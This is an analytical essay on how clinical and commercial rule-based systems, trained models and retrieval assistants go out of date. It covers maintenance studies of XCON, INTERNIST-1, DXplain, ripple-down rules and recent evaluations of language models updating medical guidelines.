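A rule can also fail when neither the rule nor the software has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic for *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025). One alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. In April 2023, staff began dismissing it much more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around that time, the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the situations in which the alert appeared.

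The longest record of changing cases comes from thyroid testing. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, had 43,472 cases from late 1979 to early 1990, connected with an Australian expert system called Garvan ES-1. They used a program that learns rules from cases with known diagnoses, and asked how well such rules would have held up over the decade. (The rules took the "ripple-down" form, in which exceptions hang from the rule they correct.)

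They first divided the cases into eight consecutive batches of 5,434, each covering a little over a year on average. They learned a set of rules from each batch and tested it on the other seven. The table gives the percentage of wrong diagnoses for three of these rule sets.

| Rules learned from | Same batch | 1 batch later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later | 5 later | 6 later | 7 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
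| Batch 1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Batch 3 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.8 | | |
| Batch 5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | | | | |

The very low error rates on the same batch mean little, because the program had already seen those cases. In the later columns, the error rate for rules from the first batch rose from 4 percent to 14 percent over four batches and then stopped rising. Rules from the fifth batch hardly deteriorated. Most of the decay therefore happened in the middle of the decade, and a constant c would have been too low for those years and too high afterwards.

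Gaines and Compton then simulated a system that kept learning. They relearned the rules after every 500 cases (roughly every six weeks), using all the cases so far, and tested them on the next 500. Errors fell to a low level by late 1982, rose again in 1983 and 1984, and then declined steadily to below 2 percent in the most recent period. Gaines and Compton link the 1984 errors to new hospital procedures introduced when work on the expert system began. The program was now receiving different information, though thyroid disease itself had presumably not changed.

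Frequent relearning clearly helped in the long run. It did not prevent the period of poor performance, because the program could learn the new pattern only from cases that had already arrived. The simulation also had a correct diagnosis for every case, which an expert would have to supply in a working hospital.

### Trained models in hospitals today

Recent evidence suggests modern medical models have the same problem. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody retrained them or changed their settings. One predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the first higher 80 percent of the time before deployment, 79 percent in the first six months of use, and 75 percent after that.

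The sepsis model's predicted probabilities deteriorated sooner than its ranking of patients. The calibration slope, a common measure of such probabilities, is 1 when predicted risks vary as much as real ones, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The model's slope dropped from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen almost nothing wrong in those first months, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed level of risk could already have been flagging too many or too few patients.

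The decline correlated more with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics, which had little to do with it. Some laboratory values, for example, had not arrived when the model ran. This is a correlation in four systems at one organization, so it can't establish the cause. But it fits the hospital alerts and the thyroid cases, where the problems also came largely from how people recorded and transmitted information.

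### Assistants that look things up

A language model has no rules to edit, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. One common remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. A hospital can then update its assistant by replacing a document. In some ways this is a great improvement on editing thousands of rules, but outdated documents can still cause harm.

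Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official recommendations or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. They asked models about each one, then asked again with a document that supported the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of those wrong when given a single outdated one. Smaller open models switched from right to wrong on 30 to 37 percent of the questions they had answered correctly when the prompt included no instruction to trust the document, and on 66 to 75 percent when it included an instruction to follow it. A curated assistant is likely to have such an instruction, since it is restricted to approved sources so that it will rely on them.

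Putting dates on the documents helped little. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old document twice, once with a current date before its recommendation lapsed and once with a date after, and the answers changed only modestly. When the prompt included the date the document stopped applying, the larger models switched to the right answer in at least 47 of 50 cases.

These tests supplied one document at a time, whereas a real collection would often contain the new version too. Having the new version may not be enough, because on *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with outdated and current answers, search tools returned outdated passages more than half the time. *SentryLine* (2026) states that existing retrieval tools, including the one run by the cancer society ASCO, treat each guideline as fixed and cannot detect when a recommendation has been replaced. SentryLine is a rival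 system, so its developers' criticism calls for some caution.

Even when given the right document, a language model may apply only part of a change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98 percent of its answers but included everything important about it in only 78 percent. Typical failures were leaving out a condition on who should get a treatment or giving a recommendation the wrong strength. The 78 percent figure reflects a strict standard, though, and the graders (another language model, partly checked by clinicians) rated 92 percent of the answers clinically correct. An expert system can't fail this way, because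 once someone has corrected a rule, the engine applies all of it.

### How soon anyone notices

Missing alerts are among the hardest forms of decay to notice, while alerts that appear when they shouldn't are the easiest, because they interrupt people. In the collection from 14 sites, users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Alerts appeared wrongly in 33 cases and failed to appear in only 18, but as Wright and colleagues note, users seldom report a missing alert, so the real proportion of silent failures is probably higher. One hospital lost its connection to an outside service that checked imaging orders, and for four days its doctors saw none of the usual warnings. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out because automatic monitoring detected a drop from more than 1,000 alerts a day to zero.

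Counting alerts is easy, and more hospitals could do it, but someone still has to interpret the counts. When Kassakian and colleagues tried standard statistical tests on their alerts, the tests caught 18 of the 19 checkable odd patterns that the expert had seen, but also flagged 44 other alerts. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* describes eight malfunctions that researchers found by closely monitoring one alert about blood pressure in kidney patients. Most were mistakes in design or construction. Hospitals that monitor their alerts less closely probably have more faults than they know about.

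A legal rule base gives no sign that it is out of date, because its answers look the same after a law changes as they did before. A maintainer has to watch published statutes and judgments to find out what has changed.

With trained models, the owner can eventually compare predictions with what happened to the patients. Those outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive for the sepsis model and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic model. Missing inputs are visible at once, and Kopanitsa recommends tracking them as an early warning. Few people seem to do either. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a 2026 appraisal of models for antibiotic resistance, found only one study that had measured drift as it happened, and performance declined in that study.

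Stale documents may be the hardest problem for users of a retrieval assistant to spot, because the answer is fluent and can cite a genuine official document that says exactly what the assistant claims. Maintainers have an easier time because they can list the documents and read them, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a trained model. The results on stated end dates suggest that maintainers could record when each document stops applying and make sure the model sees that date. Somebody still has to find out that a document has stopped applying, as British Coal's clerks did about twice a week.

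## Staffing, cost and why most early systems were abandoned

By the end of 1980, Digital had 12 people maintaining XCON. Few owners of early commercial expert systems had a staff like that, and by 1992 most of those systems were out of use. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced what became of them and looked for the reasons.

### What happened to the first wave

Gill started from a 1987 catalog of commercial applications, traced an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Over the five years to 1992, owners abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive. If all the others were gone and the rate of loss was constant, about 20 percent of the remaining systems disappeared each year. At that rate, an organization with ten narrow tools would lose two in the first year.

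Gill found that these systems were abandoned mainly for managerial reasons: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Most had not failed technically or missed their economic targets.

Everything on the list could happen to the heating firm within a year. The firm's knowledge engineer takes a better job, and the manager gives the rules to a programmer who has never met the boiler specialists. The boiler that runs at 0.5 bar goes on sale, and the programmer doesn't hear about it. After a few wasted visits, the clerks go back to asking a specialist. When the firm buys a new telephone system, nobody asks for the boiler program to be connected to it. The program falls out of use even though it passed every test it was given and cost no more than planned.

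It is hard to say whether management or upkeep ended the program in this story. A firm can often keep a developer by paying more, and a failed handover usually means nobody set aside time for the new maintainer to learn the rules. "Managerial" causes can therefore include the cost of upkeep, if the original economic targets left that cost out.

The catalog Gill used probably favored systems that looked good in 1987. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems initially reported as successes, so the survival rate for all expert systems may have been lower than a third. Gill's study also had no comparison group. Companies replace ordinary software too, and it's hard to tell how unusual the losses were without knowing how much of it they dropped in the same five years.

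A telephone survey also depends on what people say about their own systems. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, an online list from the 1990s, describes, for example, ACORN, which advised nurses at Westminster Hospital in London on whether to send patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit. Its 15 users claimed to consult it in 77 percent of eligible cases, but patient records contained clear evidence of use in only 23 percent. Some nurses may have used it without leaving a record. The hospital stopped using ACORN in 1990, after three years, although a revised version seemed to have cut the typical wait for admission by 20 minutes.

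Accounts published at the time were much more positive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. This doesn't really contradict Gill, because companies write about new systems and seldom about the ones they have switched off.

### How heavy was the work?

The best evidence that upkeep was bearable comes from Britain. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, reported in 1987 on visits to companies that included British Telecom, Shell, Rolls-Royce and British Coal. They called the care of knowledge bases a serious responsibility, but "far less onerous and more immediately rewarding than for large COBOL programs." (COBOL was a standard language for business software.)

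The British systems were small compared with XCON. A typical one took between three person-months and two person-years to build. British Telecom's fault-finder for office telephones had 270 rules, and a knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system finished it in 14 weeks. XCON had 6,200 rules in the same year. Most of the British systems were also still new, and XCON had seemed easy to extend when it was new.

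D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins approached 15 organizations that seemed likely to have interesting experience, without trying to find a representative sample. They left out the banks, which they thought were not yet ready to talk. Five of the 15 were consultancies, software houses or other service companies.

One of their cases suggests that a large rule base can sometimes be easy to hand over. The consultants Coopers & Lybrand built a program for Britain's health department that reviewed the performance of health authorities. It had 8,000 rules and was built in three person-months. That is more than 100 rules per working day, so most of them probably followed a few patterns. The department's staff later expanded it to 11,000 rules, more than XCON had in 1988. They had worked with the consultants during development, and the program was divided into 12 areas of care, such as psychiatry and care of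 the elderly. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins point out that rule counts from different tools aren't strictly comparable, but the number of rules alone is a poor guide to the work involved.

The same survey supports Gill on staffing. The average team had two or three members, sometimes including the expert, and a site often had only one or two knowledge engineers, so an illness or a resignation could stop the work. Projects also depended on a local manager who protected them, and they tended to decline when that manager moved to another post. Practitioners gave this as the main reason some large projects failed.

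Even cheap upkeep may therefore not get done. If a small system needs only a tenth of one person's time, the firm is unlikely to hire a replacement when that person leaves. The job passes to a colleague who already has other work. This is a problem for a strategy that relies on many narrow systems, since each may be too small to justify its own maintainer.

### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues disagree with the British survey about the cost. They cite an estimate that maintenance makes up 70 percent of the lifetime cost of ordinary software, and judge that knowledge bases are even more expensive. Expertise changes often, and a rule base with little internal structure may need complete retesting after a small change. The rule base can also become inconsistent if a second expert sees the subject differently from the one who supplied the original rules.

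They base this on eight systems they helped develop at Nokia's research center between 1986 and 1990. All eight counted as successes, so the sample can't be used to estimate a survival rate, but it does show what happened to each system over a decade or more.

| System | Task | Lifetime | Outcome by 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and other complex equipment | From 1986 | A separate company had developed it since 1989 |
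| RFT | Designing radio circuits | From 1987 | Only the graphical interface was still in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | From 1987 | Moved to a separate company in 1992; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Configuring cables | 1989–1996 | Ended without going beyond limited, mostly trial use |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | 1990–1997 | Ended as the fixed-line exchange business declined |
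| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | 1988–1992 | Ended |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | From 1990 | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a Finnish bank | From 1986 | Possibly still in use |

RFT's developers had collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. A prototype was fairly easy to make, but updating the rules became a problem. The part that lasted was the screen on which engineers drew their circuits. Nokia Planner, which was supposed to automate project planning, changed in a similar way. Its users mostly preferred to move tasks by hand, and its specialized knowledge mattered less than its developers had expected.

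So a system can stay in use for more than ten years without anyone keeping a large body of rules correct for that long. Of the eight systems, only MATIAS successfully used if-then rules in regular operation. It had a few thousand, and Nurminen and colleagues report the usual difficulties in checking and maintaining them.

### Fifty person-years of disease profiles

Medicine has better records of how much work these systems took. INTERNIST-1, which began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, suggested diagnoses across all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base was a set of disease profiles, each listing the findings that occur in a disease, such as symptoms and test results. Each finding had one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, estimates in *A History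 of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years.

A new profile usually took two to four weeks of full-time reading. The contributor, often a student or a young doctor working as a volunteer, read 50 to 250 journal articles and could list a finding only if two separate groups had reported it. The average profile had 85 findings. A seminar led by Jack Myers, a former head of the university's department of medicine, then reviewed the profile. Myers had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library.

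After that, upkeep was an almost daily job. If the program missed a diagnosis that a biopsy or autopsy had confirmed, the maintainer, usually Myers, looked for a gap in the knowledge base. Myers filled gaps only with facts from the medical literature and refused to adjust numbers just to make the program get a case right. The team analyzed about 2,000 test cases over two decades and reran the textbook ones every two or three years to check that later changes hadn't made the program worse. It also reviewed the literature on each disease from scratch every five to ten years, or sooner after a major discovery. For example, the profile of Legionnaires' disease first relied on isolated case reports, and Myers redid it in 1980 after larger studies appeared.

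This was feasible partly because the project had chosen knowledge that changes slowly. Miller puts the rate of change at 1 to 3 percent of a typical disease's findings per year. The best treatments change much faster, with a half-life of a few years. Active research on MYCIN ended in 1978, and within five years its knowledge of antibiotics was badly outdated because a new generation of drugs had arrived.

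Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995), in *Evaluation of Long-Term Maintenance of a Large Medical Knowledge Base*, asked five physicians who had not built the knowledge base to update 15 profiles, and a review group then settled the final versions. The process changed 16 percent of all entries, mainly because of new evidence. At 1 to 3 percent a year, changes would take roughly 6 to 17 years to add up to that much. They were very uneven, affecting up to 95 percent of the entries in a single profile and far more laboratory results than symptoms. The study is encouraging about handover because it shows that newcomers can do the work if they have a clear method and experienced reviewers.

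When a colleague designed a richer way of representing diseases, including how they develop over time, Myers replied that he had already spent a person-decade on the existing knowledge base and did not have another person-century left. Miller and Myers instead reused the old profiles in Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers.

Funding became a problem once the program was mature. According to Miller, research agencies stop funding a project when it turns into continuing development. It then needs support from its home institution, fees from users of an open-source version, or a company to sell it. A member of the QMR team formed such a company in 1990, and First Databank, part of the Hearst Corporation, bought it a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and QMR is no longer on the market. Miller suspects poor user training was the reason. At medical meetings,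 the team had found that even very capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

### How DXplain has lasted

DXplain does a similar job to QMR and is still running. Its developers at Massachusetts General Hospital began work in 1984. According to the hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*, the first version covered about 500 diseases in 1986, and the version released nationally a year later covered about 2,000. It now covers more than 2,400. Coverage has grown so little since 1987 that most of the later work on the knowledge base has probably gone into revising existing material.

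In an interview with the hospital's magazine, Proto (2015), Edward Hoffer explained how DXplain's knowledge base is maintained. He and the pediatrician Mitchell Feldman, the medical editors, regularly scanned more than 100 journals, turned vague words such as "often" into numbers, and asked the hospital's specialists when the literature gave no answer. Users' comments also lead to changes, as the developers had planned. In an early paper on DXplain, Barnett wrote that doctors' criticisms would play an important part in improving the knowledge base.

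Two editors could not maintain DXplain by the Pittsburgh method. At two to four weeks per disease, reviewing all 2,400 diseases would take 100 to 200 person-years. Hoffer and Feldman save time by reading selectively. For pancreatic cancer, Hoffer said, they ignore most of the 200,000 published articles and look for the few in which a major medical center describes its last 200 patients. They may miss some rare findings this way, but it makes the work manageable for two people.

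The hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science supports DXplain, and hospitals, medical schools and other health care organizations pay an annual license fee that depends on the kind of institution. The hospital doesn't publish how much of the cost these fees cover. Staff continuity has probably also helped. *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, from Mass General Brigham, lists both Hoffer and Feldman among the researchers who compared DXplain with language models in 2025. Such continuity is unusually lucky for a knowledge base, and it means the hospital has yet to face the kind of handover that ended many of Gill's systems.

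IBM's Watson for Oncology, a much later system that suggested cancer treatments, had a far richer owner and covered a subject that changed much faster. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it on cases and supplied the recommended treatments, so it depended on scarce experts much as QMR had. IBM eventually withdrew it, and in 2022 sold much of its health-data business to an investment firm. Upkeep may not have been the main reason IBM withdrew Watson, since doctors had also criticized the quality of its advice.

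### What the survivors had in common

Successful upkeep seems to depend on whether the owner employs enough people for the rate of change. A stable field makes upkeep cheaper, and DXplain benefits from covering symptoms and diagnoses but not treatments. But stability is not essential. XCON stayed accurate while about half its rules changed every year, and Nurminen and colleagues judged that none of their eight systems had a stable environment. Stability also wasn't enough to sustain QMR, whose subject changed as slowly as DXplain's.

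Six of the eight Nokia systems also had a fairly wide scope, contrary to common advice at the time. They gave rough help with many tasks and left the user to finish the job. Nurminen and colleagues argue that changes in technology put a narrower system at greater risk, because even a small change can remove the need for it. For example, a program that diagnoses one model of boiler becomes useless when the last of those boilers is gone. One that lists likely faults for any boiler would still be of some use. This is a disadvantage of narrowness, although even the wider systems stayed within one field and were nothing like a general model. MATIAS, which had a narrow scope and may still have been running after 15 years, shows that the risk can be manageable.

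Long-lived systems generally had an organization that kept paying for them. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* reports that upkeep is often neglected and that even the most advanced health care institutions have trouble keeping their systems current. But an owner with money can lose interest. Nokia stopped using DXCON after it had configured several hundred telephone exchanges, and QMR and Watson for Oncology both belonged to large companies. Evidence on whether management support matters is mixed. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of six systems that found it did and a survey of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont that found it did not. Most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer, who may not have needed much from management. INTERNIST-1 relied for years on research grants and on volunteers attracted by Myers's reputation, which worked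 well but would be hard for another organization to copy.

The systems that survived also had to move to new computers. Gill notes that many AI vendors failed or reorganized. Nokia's developers found that the remaining suppliers of specialized tools gave too little support, and they moved most of their systems to ordinary programming languages and personal computers. DXplain went from a dial-up medical network to stand-alone PCs and then to the web. Each move costs money, even if every fact in the knowledge base is still correct. QMR did not survive, although it had also moved to personal computers.

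It also helped if experts met the system's errors in their daily work, as Digital's technical editors and Myers did. Most of the Nokia systems were for expert users, who could correct a poor suggestion and had a reason to want the program improved. RFT's users were engineers too, but its design rules still proved too hard to maintain. MATIAS was maintained even though its users were bank staff who were not loan experts and relied on its answers more or less blindly. But most of its knowledge came from written loan policies and regulations, so a maintainer could check a rule against the document without waiting for an expert to notice a mistake.

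## Designs that make upkeep cheaper

At Digital, a technical editor who noticed a mistake in a configuration had to report it to someone else, who changed the rules. The developers of GARVAN-ES1, an Australian expert system for thyroid tests, also relied on experts to explain what was wrong. Paul Compton, one of the developers, came to think these explanations were part of the upkeep problem.

GARVAN-ES1 added comments to thyroid laboratory reports to help general practitioners decide what to do about the results. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Thyroid disease hardly changed in those years, but staff kept changing the rules. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) recounts Compton's experience that there was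 always one more essential change to make.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, concluded that experts "never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why the decision is correct. The justification depends on the context. Suppose a pathologist says a patient has an underactive thyroid, and a colleague who thinks the patient is healthy asks why. The pathologist points to a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. If the colleague had instead suspected that the patient's dose of thyroid medication was too low, the pathologist would have said that the patient doesn't take any. Both answers are accurate, but a knowledge engineer who turns the first into a general rule gets a program that reports a new disease in patients who only need a higher dose.

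### Attaching exceptions to the rule that erred

Compton's remedy was to record each justification together with the case that prompted it. In ripple-down rules, the expert repeats a short cycle, usually without a knowledge engineer:

1. The expert looks at the program's conclusion for a real case and, if it is wrong, enters the right one.
2. The program finds the rule that produced the wrong conclusion and retrieves the case for which somebody originally wrote that rule.
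3. The program lists the differences between the two cases, and the expert picks one or more that justify the new conclusion.
4. The program adds a rule with those conditions as an exception to the rule that erred, and stores the new case with it.

In the pure form of the method, nobody ever edits or deletes a rule.

Suppose the heating firm throws out its boiler program and starts again with one default rule, which passes every call to a specialist. The first call comes from a house where the gauge reads 0.6 bar and nobody has refilled the boiler recently. The specialist enters "refill the boiler" and gives the low pressure as the reason. The second caller also has a reading of 0.6 bar but refilled the boiler nine days ago. The program recommends a refill and the specialist wants a leak visit, so the program shows the only difference between the two calls, which is the recent refill. The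 third call comes from a flat with the new boiler that runs normally at 0.5 bar. The program recommends a refill again. It lists three differences from the first call (the reading, the flat and the boiler model), and the specialist picks the model. The knowledge base now looks like this:

- **Default:** pass the call to a specialist.
  - **Low pressure:** if the gauge reads below 1 bar, tell the customer to refill the boiler.
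    - **Leak:** if the customer refilled it within the past month, book an engineer.
    - **New model:** if the boiler is the 0.5-bar model, tell the customer the pressure is normal.

The engine starts with the top rule. Whenever a rule holds, the engine tests that rule's exceptions in the order they were added and moves to the first one that holds. If none holds, it uses the rule's own conclusion.

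In the firm's old program, a rule about service contracts could stop a customer from getting a leak visit, depending on what the clerk typed last. In this design, a specialist who corrected a refill recommendation for a contract customer would create a third exception below the other two, so the engine would still reach the leak exception first. The design guarantees, as XCON's did not, that a new exception can change the answer only in cases that the rule being corrected used to decide, so nobody has to search the rest of the knowledge base for side effects.

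The guarantee does not cover the other cases decided by the rule that gave the wrong answer. If the specialist had picked "flat" instead of the boiler model, the program would have accepted it, because the stored call came from a house. Everyone in a flat with low pressure would then be told that their boiler was fine. Checking against stored cases catches a condition that contradicts an earlier decision, but not one based on an accidental difference between cases.

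Keeping repairs local also causes repetition. An owner of the new model might worry about the reading of 0.5 bar, top up the boiler, and call nine days later when the gauge is back at 0.5. The engine would reach the leak exception and book an engineer. The specialist would then have to enter the fact about the new model a second time, as an exception to the leak exception.

The original method allows only one conclusion per case, although a caller might need both a leak visit and a reminder about a service contract. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, tested a version that removes this limit. The engine tries every top-level rule and follows the exceptions under each one that holds. A new rule may then apply to many stored cases, so the program shows them to the expert one at a time. The expert picks a condition that separates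 the new case from the one shown, and the program drops every stored case that the condition excludes. They repeat this until every remaining stored case should also get the new conclusion.

To test this at scale, Kang and colleagues replaced the human expert with a simulated one, made of rules that a learning program had derived from complete data sets, including the GARVAN-ES1 cases. They built each knowledge base from up to three quarters of the cases and measured errors on the rest. The error rates were comparable to those of the learning program itself, which did slightly better after seeing many cases. A simulated expert that picked differences at random did worse, so the method depends on the user's knowledge. The simulated experts never revised a conclusion about a case, whereas doctors do when medicine advances.

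Kang and colleagues also describe PEIRS, the first system of this kind in routine use, which commented on chemical pathology reports. It grew from about 200 rules to about 1,800 while the laboratory was using it. An expert added all of them, and a programmer was needed only to set up the data at the start.

### Sixteen thousand rules in 353 hours

The most detailed record comes from Labwizard, a commercial successor. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2006) reported in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* that the system processed 6 million cases over 29 months and that laboratory staff edited fewer than 1.5 percent of the reports. In the same period, pathologists wrote more than 16,000 rules in 353 hours, or about 77 seconds per rule. That is about 27 rules per working day, more than twice the rate of change at XCON, for only 12 hours of work a month.

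The 77 seconds do not include the medical judgment behind each rule or the time spent checking reports. Pathologists would have made some of these judgments anyway, but the program created much of the checking. About 100 reports per sub-field per day still needed review. If each took 15 seconds, one sub-field would need 25 minutes a day, or about 250 hours over the 29 months. Checking two sub-fields would take longer than writing all the rules.

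Counting rules is also a poor way to measure the work. Two experts in the same sub-field built knowledge bases of about 1,000 and 9,300 rules, which is 21 and 199 hours of work at 77 seconds per rule. A low average time per rule is less impressive when the number of rules varies this much. The larger set may have produced more specific comments, or it may have repeated the same facts in many places, as the boiler example does.

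The edit rate may make the system look more accurate than it was, because a busy reviewer can let a vague or slightly outdated comment through. The researchers who wrote the paper also held shares or options in the company that sells Labwizard.

Even so, the basic result seems hard to dismiss. If the true effort was ten times the recorded hours, it would still come to only about two person-years over 29 months, or less than one full-time employee. Experts did the work themselves, which also avoids the handovers that ended many early commercial systems, and a laboratory that loses a pathologist has to hire another one anyway.

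### Descriptions that a program can check

AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The official product information was in engineering drawings that many employees couldn't read, so staff had copied parts of it into paper guides, spreadsheets and small PC programs, which then went out of date separately. PROSE kept the information in one knowledge base that the sales, engineering and customer service staff all used.

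PROSE's knowledge base was declarative, meaning that it described what a valid product looks like and left the order of work to other parts of the program. Wright and colleagues at AT&T give the example of a shelf with seven slots shared by signal cards and monitoring cards. One statement limits the signal cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards. A second calculates the signal cards needed by dividing the number of lines by 28 and subtracting the number of "common" cards, which supply power and connections. If a customer wants 224 lines, with one common card and two monitoring cards, the second statement requires seven signal cards (224 ÷ 28 − 1), but the first allows only five. PROSE detects the contradiction and lets the user decide which feature to give up.

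When someone loaded a changed knowledge base, the same kind of check protected maintainers by flagging descriptions that could not all be true. The language omitted "not" and a full version of "or" to keep these checks fast. The developers say these limits caused no major problems.

PROSE kept facts about the hardware in a knowledge base, and a separate search program looked for configurations that fit in one equipment bay, then in two, and so on. XCON's rule for placing a disk drive had mixed hardware facts with search instructions like these. Because PROSE separated them, its developers could handle a sweeping revision of one product by changing only the knowledge base, and all three groups of users got the new information at once.

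This evidence is weaker than Labwizard's. The developers were describing their own system less than three years after its first order, and they did not publish the hours they spent on upkeep. Product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help, but they couldn't yet update them alone. Consistent statements can also be wrong. If the factory started making the shelf with eight slots and nobody told the developers, the statements about seven slots would still agree with each other. Wright and colleagues considered the timing of such changes the real problem because they couldn't control it, and they responded partly by asking designers for earlier notice.

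### Why laboratory comments were a good place to start

Ripple-down rules work best when an expert can judge each case by itself. A pathologist reads one patient's results and a short comment, and can correct the comment without affecting anyone else's report. Most comments are also easy to get right. In the GARVAN-ES1 data that Kang and colleagues used, the right conclusion was "no comment" in 77 percent of cases, and the default rule already gave that conclusion.

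A computer configuration is harder to correct this way because its parts depend on each other. In R1, the choice of a cable could determine whether a circuit board fitted. An engineer who saw that the board was missing might have trouble saying which rule was wrong, and an exception about boards wouldn't fix a mistake about cables. Exceptions are also added only after a case has gone wrong, but a factory wants correct orders from a new product's first day. Richards notes that researchers have extended ripple-down rules to configuration and planning, so these difficulties don't rule the method out. But declarative descriptions seem a better fit for a company like AT&T.

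The method also works poorly when one change affects many rules. When Brigham and Women's Hospital changed the code for amiodarone, one alert stopped working properly. In a ripple-down knowledge base, an outdated code like that could appear in the conditions of dozens of rules, and someone following the method strictly would not edit any of them.

The stored cases can also go out of date. If a medical society changes its advice, some stored conclusions become wrong, but the program will still prompt experts to keep new rules consistent with them. Menzies calls this kind of difficulty the "recursive maintenance problem," because the knowledge that people use to maintain a knowledge base needs maintenance too.

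### Can language models write the rules?

All these designs need someone who knows the field to supply each change. If a language model could do that reliably, upkeep might stop being a serious objection to narrow systems. Recent studies suggest that models can already do much of the writing, but that people still have to check it.

Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight models to write rules equivalent to ones clinicians had already written. The clinicians' rules came from a system built by an Australian team to sort COVID-19 patients into risk levels from their symptoms and vital signs. The researchers ran the models' rules on 3,277 assessments of 109 patients. Average agreement with the clinicians' rules ranged from 32 to 82 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. In a preliminary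 round, when the researchers did not list the variables to use, models wrote rules for finding people who might have COVID-19 instead of rules for sorting patients by risk. The newest models tested were Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so current ones would probably do better. Sivasothy and colleagues think such rules could serve as a first draft and save clinicians some rounds of revision.

Results are better when the model has a text to work from. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk et al., 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.5 to translate British cancer guidelines into logical rules. The model listed the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and then wrote the rules, so a person could inspect each stage. Three clinicians judged most of the rules correct. In a test of the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 invented patients,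 about 89 percent of the system's recommendations were right, but it missed about 23 percent of those it should have made. Some of these errors arose when the model extracted facts from the patient descriptions.

The most common fault in the rules was an omission, such as leaving out the word "urgent." The model also lost the order of events in an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. An omission is hard to notice because the rest of the rule looks right, but comparing 40 rules with a guideline is still much quicker than writing them from scratch.

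Finding out what has changed is a separate job. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked two models to search the web and propose updates to a 2021 German guideline on a rare lymphoma. The official revision, published two months later, contained 30 substantive changes. The models scored 37 and 40 percent, with half credit for partial matches. They missed every change to radiotherapy and sometimes presented drugs approved only in the United States or Japan as standard treatment. One cited 12 studies that do not exist.

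Knauer and colleagues ran this test in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. Newer models have long since surpassed both. The test was also demanding because the models had to predict a committee's judgment. Models did better at checking finished guidelines. In 28 recently updated ones, they found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, as well as a few medically relevant mistakes, such as an invalid scoring formula.

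A model does much better when someone gives it the current rule. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical policy. The models answered between 51.5 and 92.7 percent of the questions correctly from memory. Most of the errors were failures to recall the current rule, and most of them disappeared once the researchers supplied it. Someone still has to keep the supplied rules up to date, and the benchmark's answer key will need updating too.

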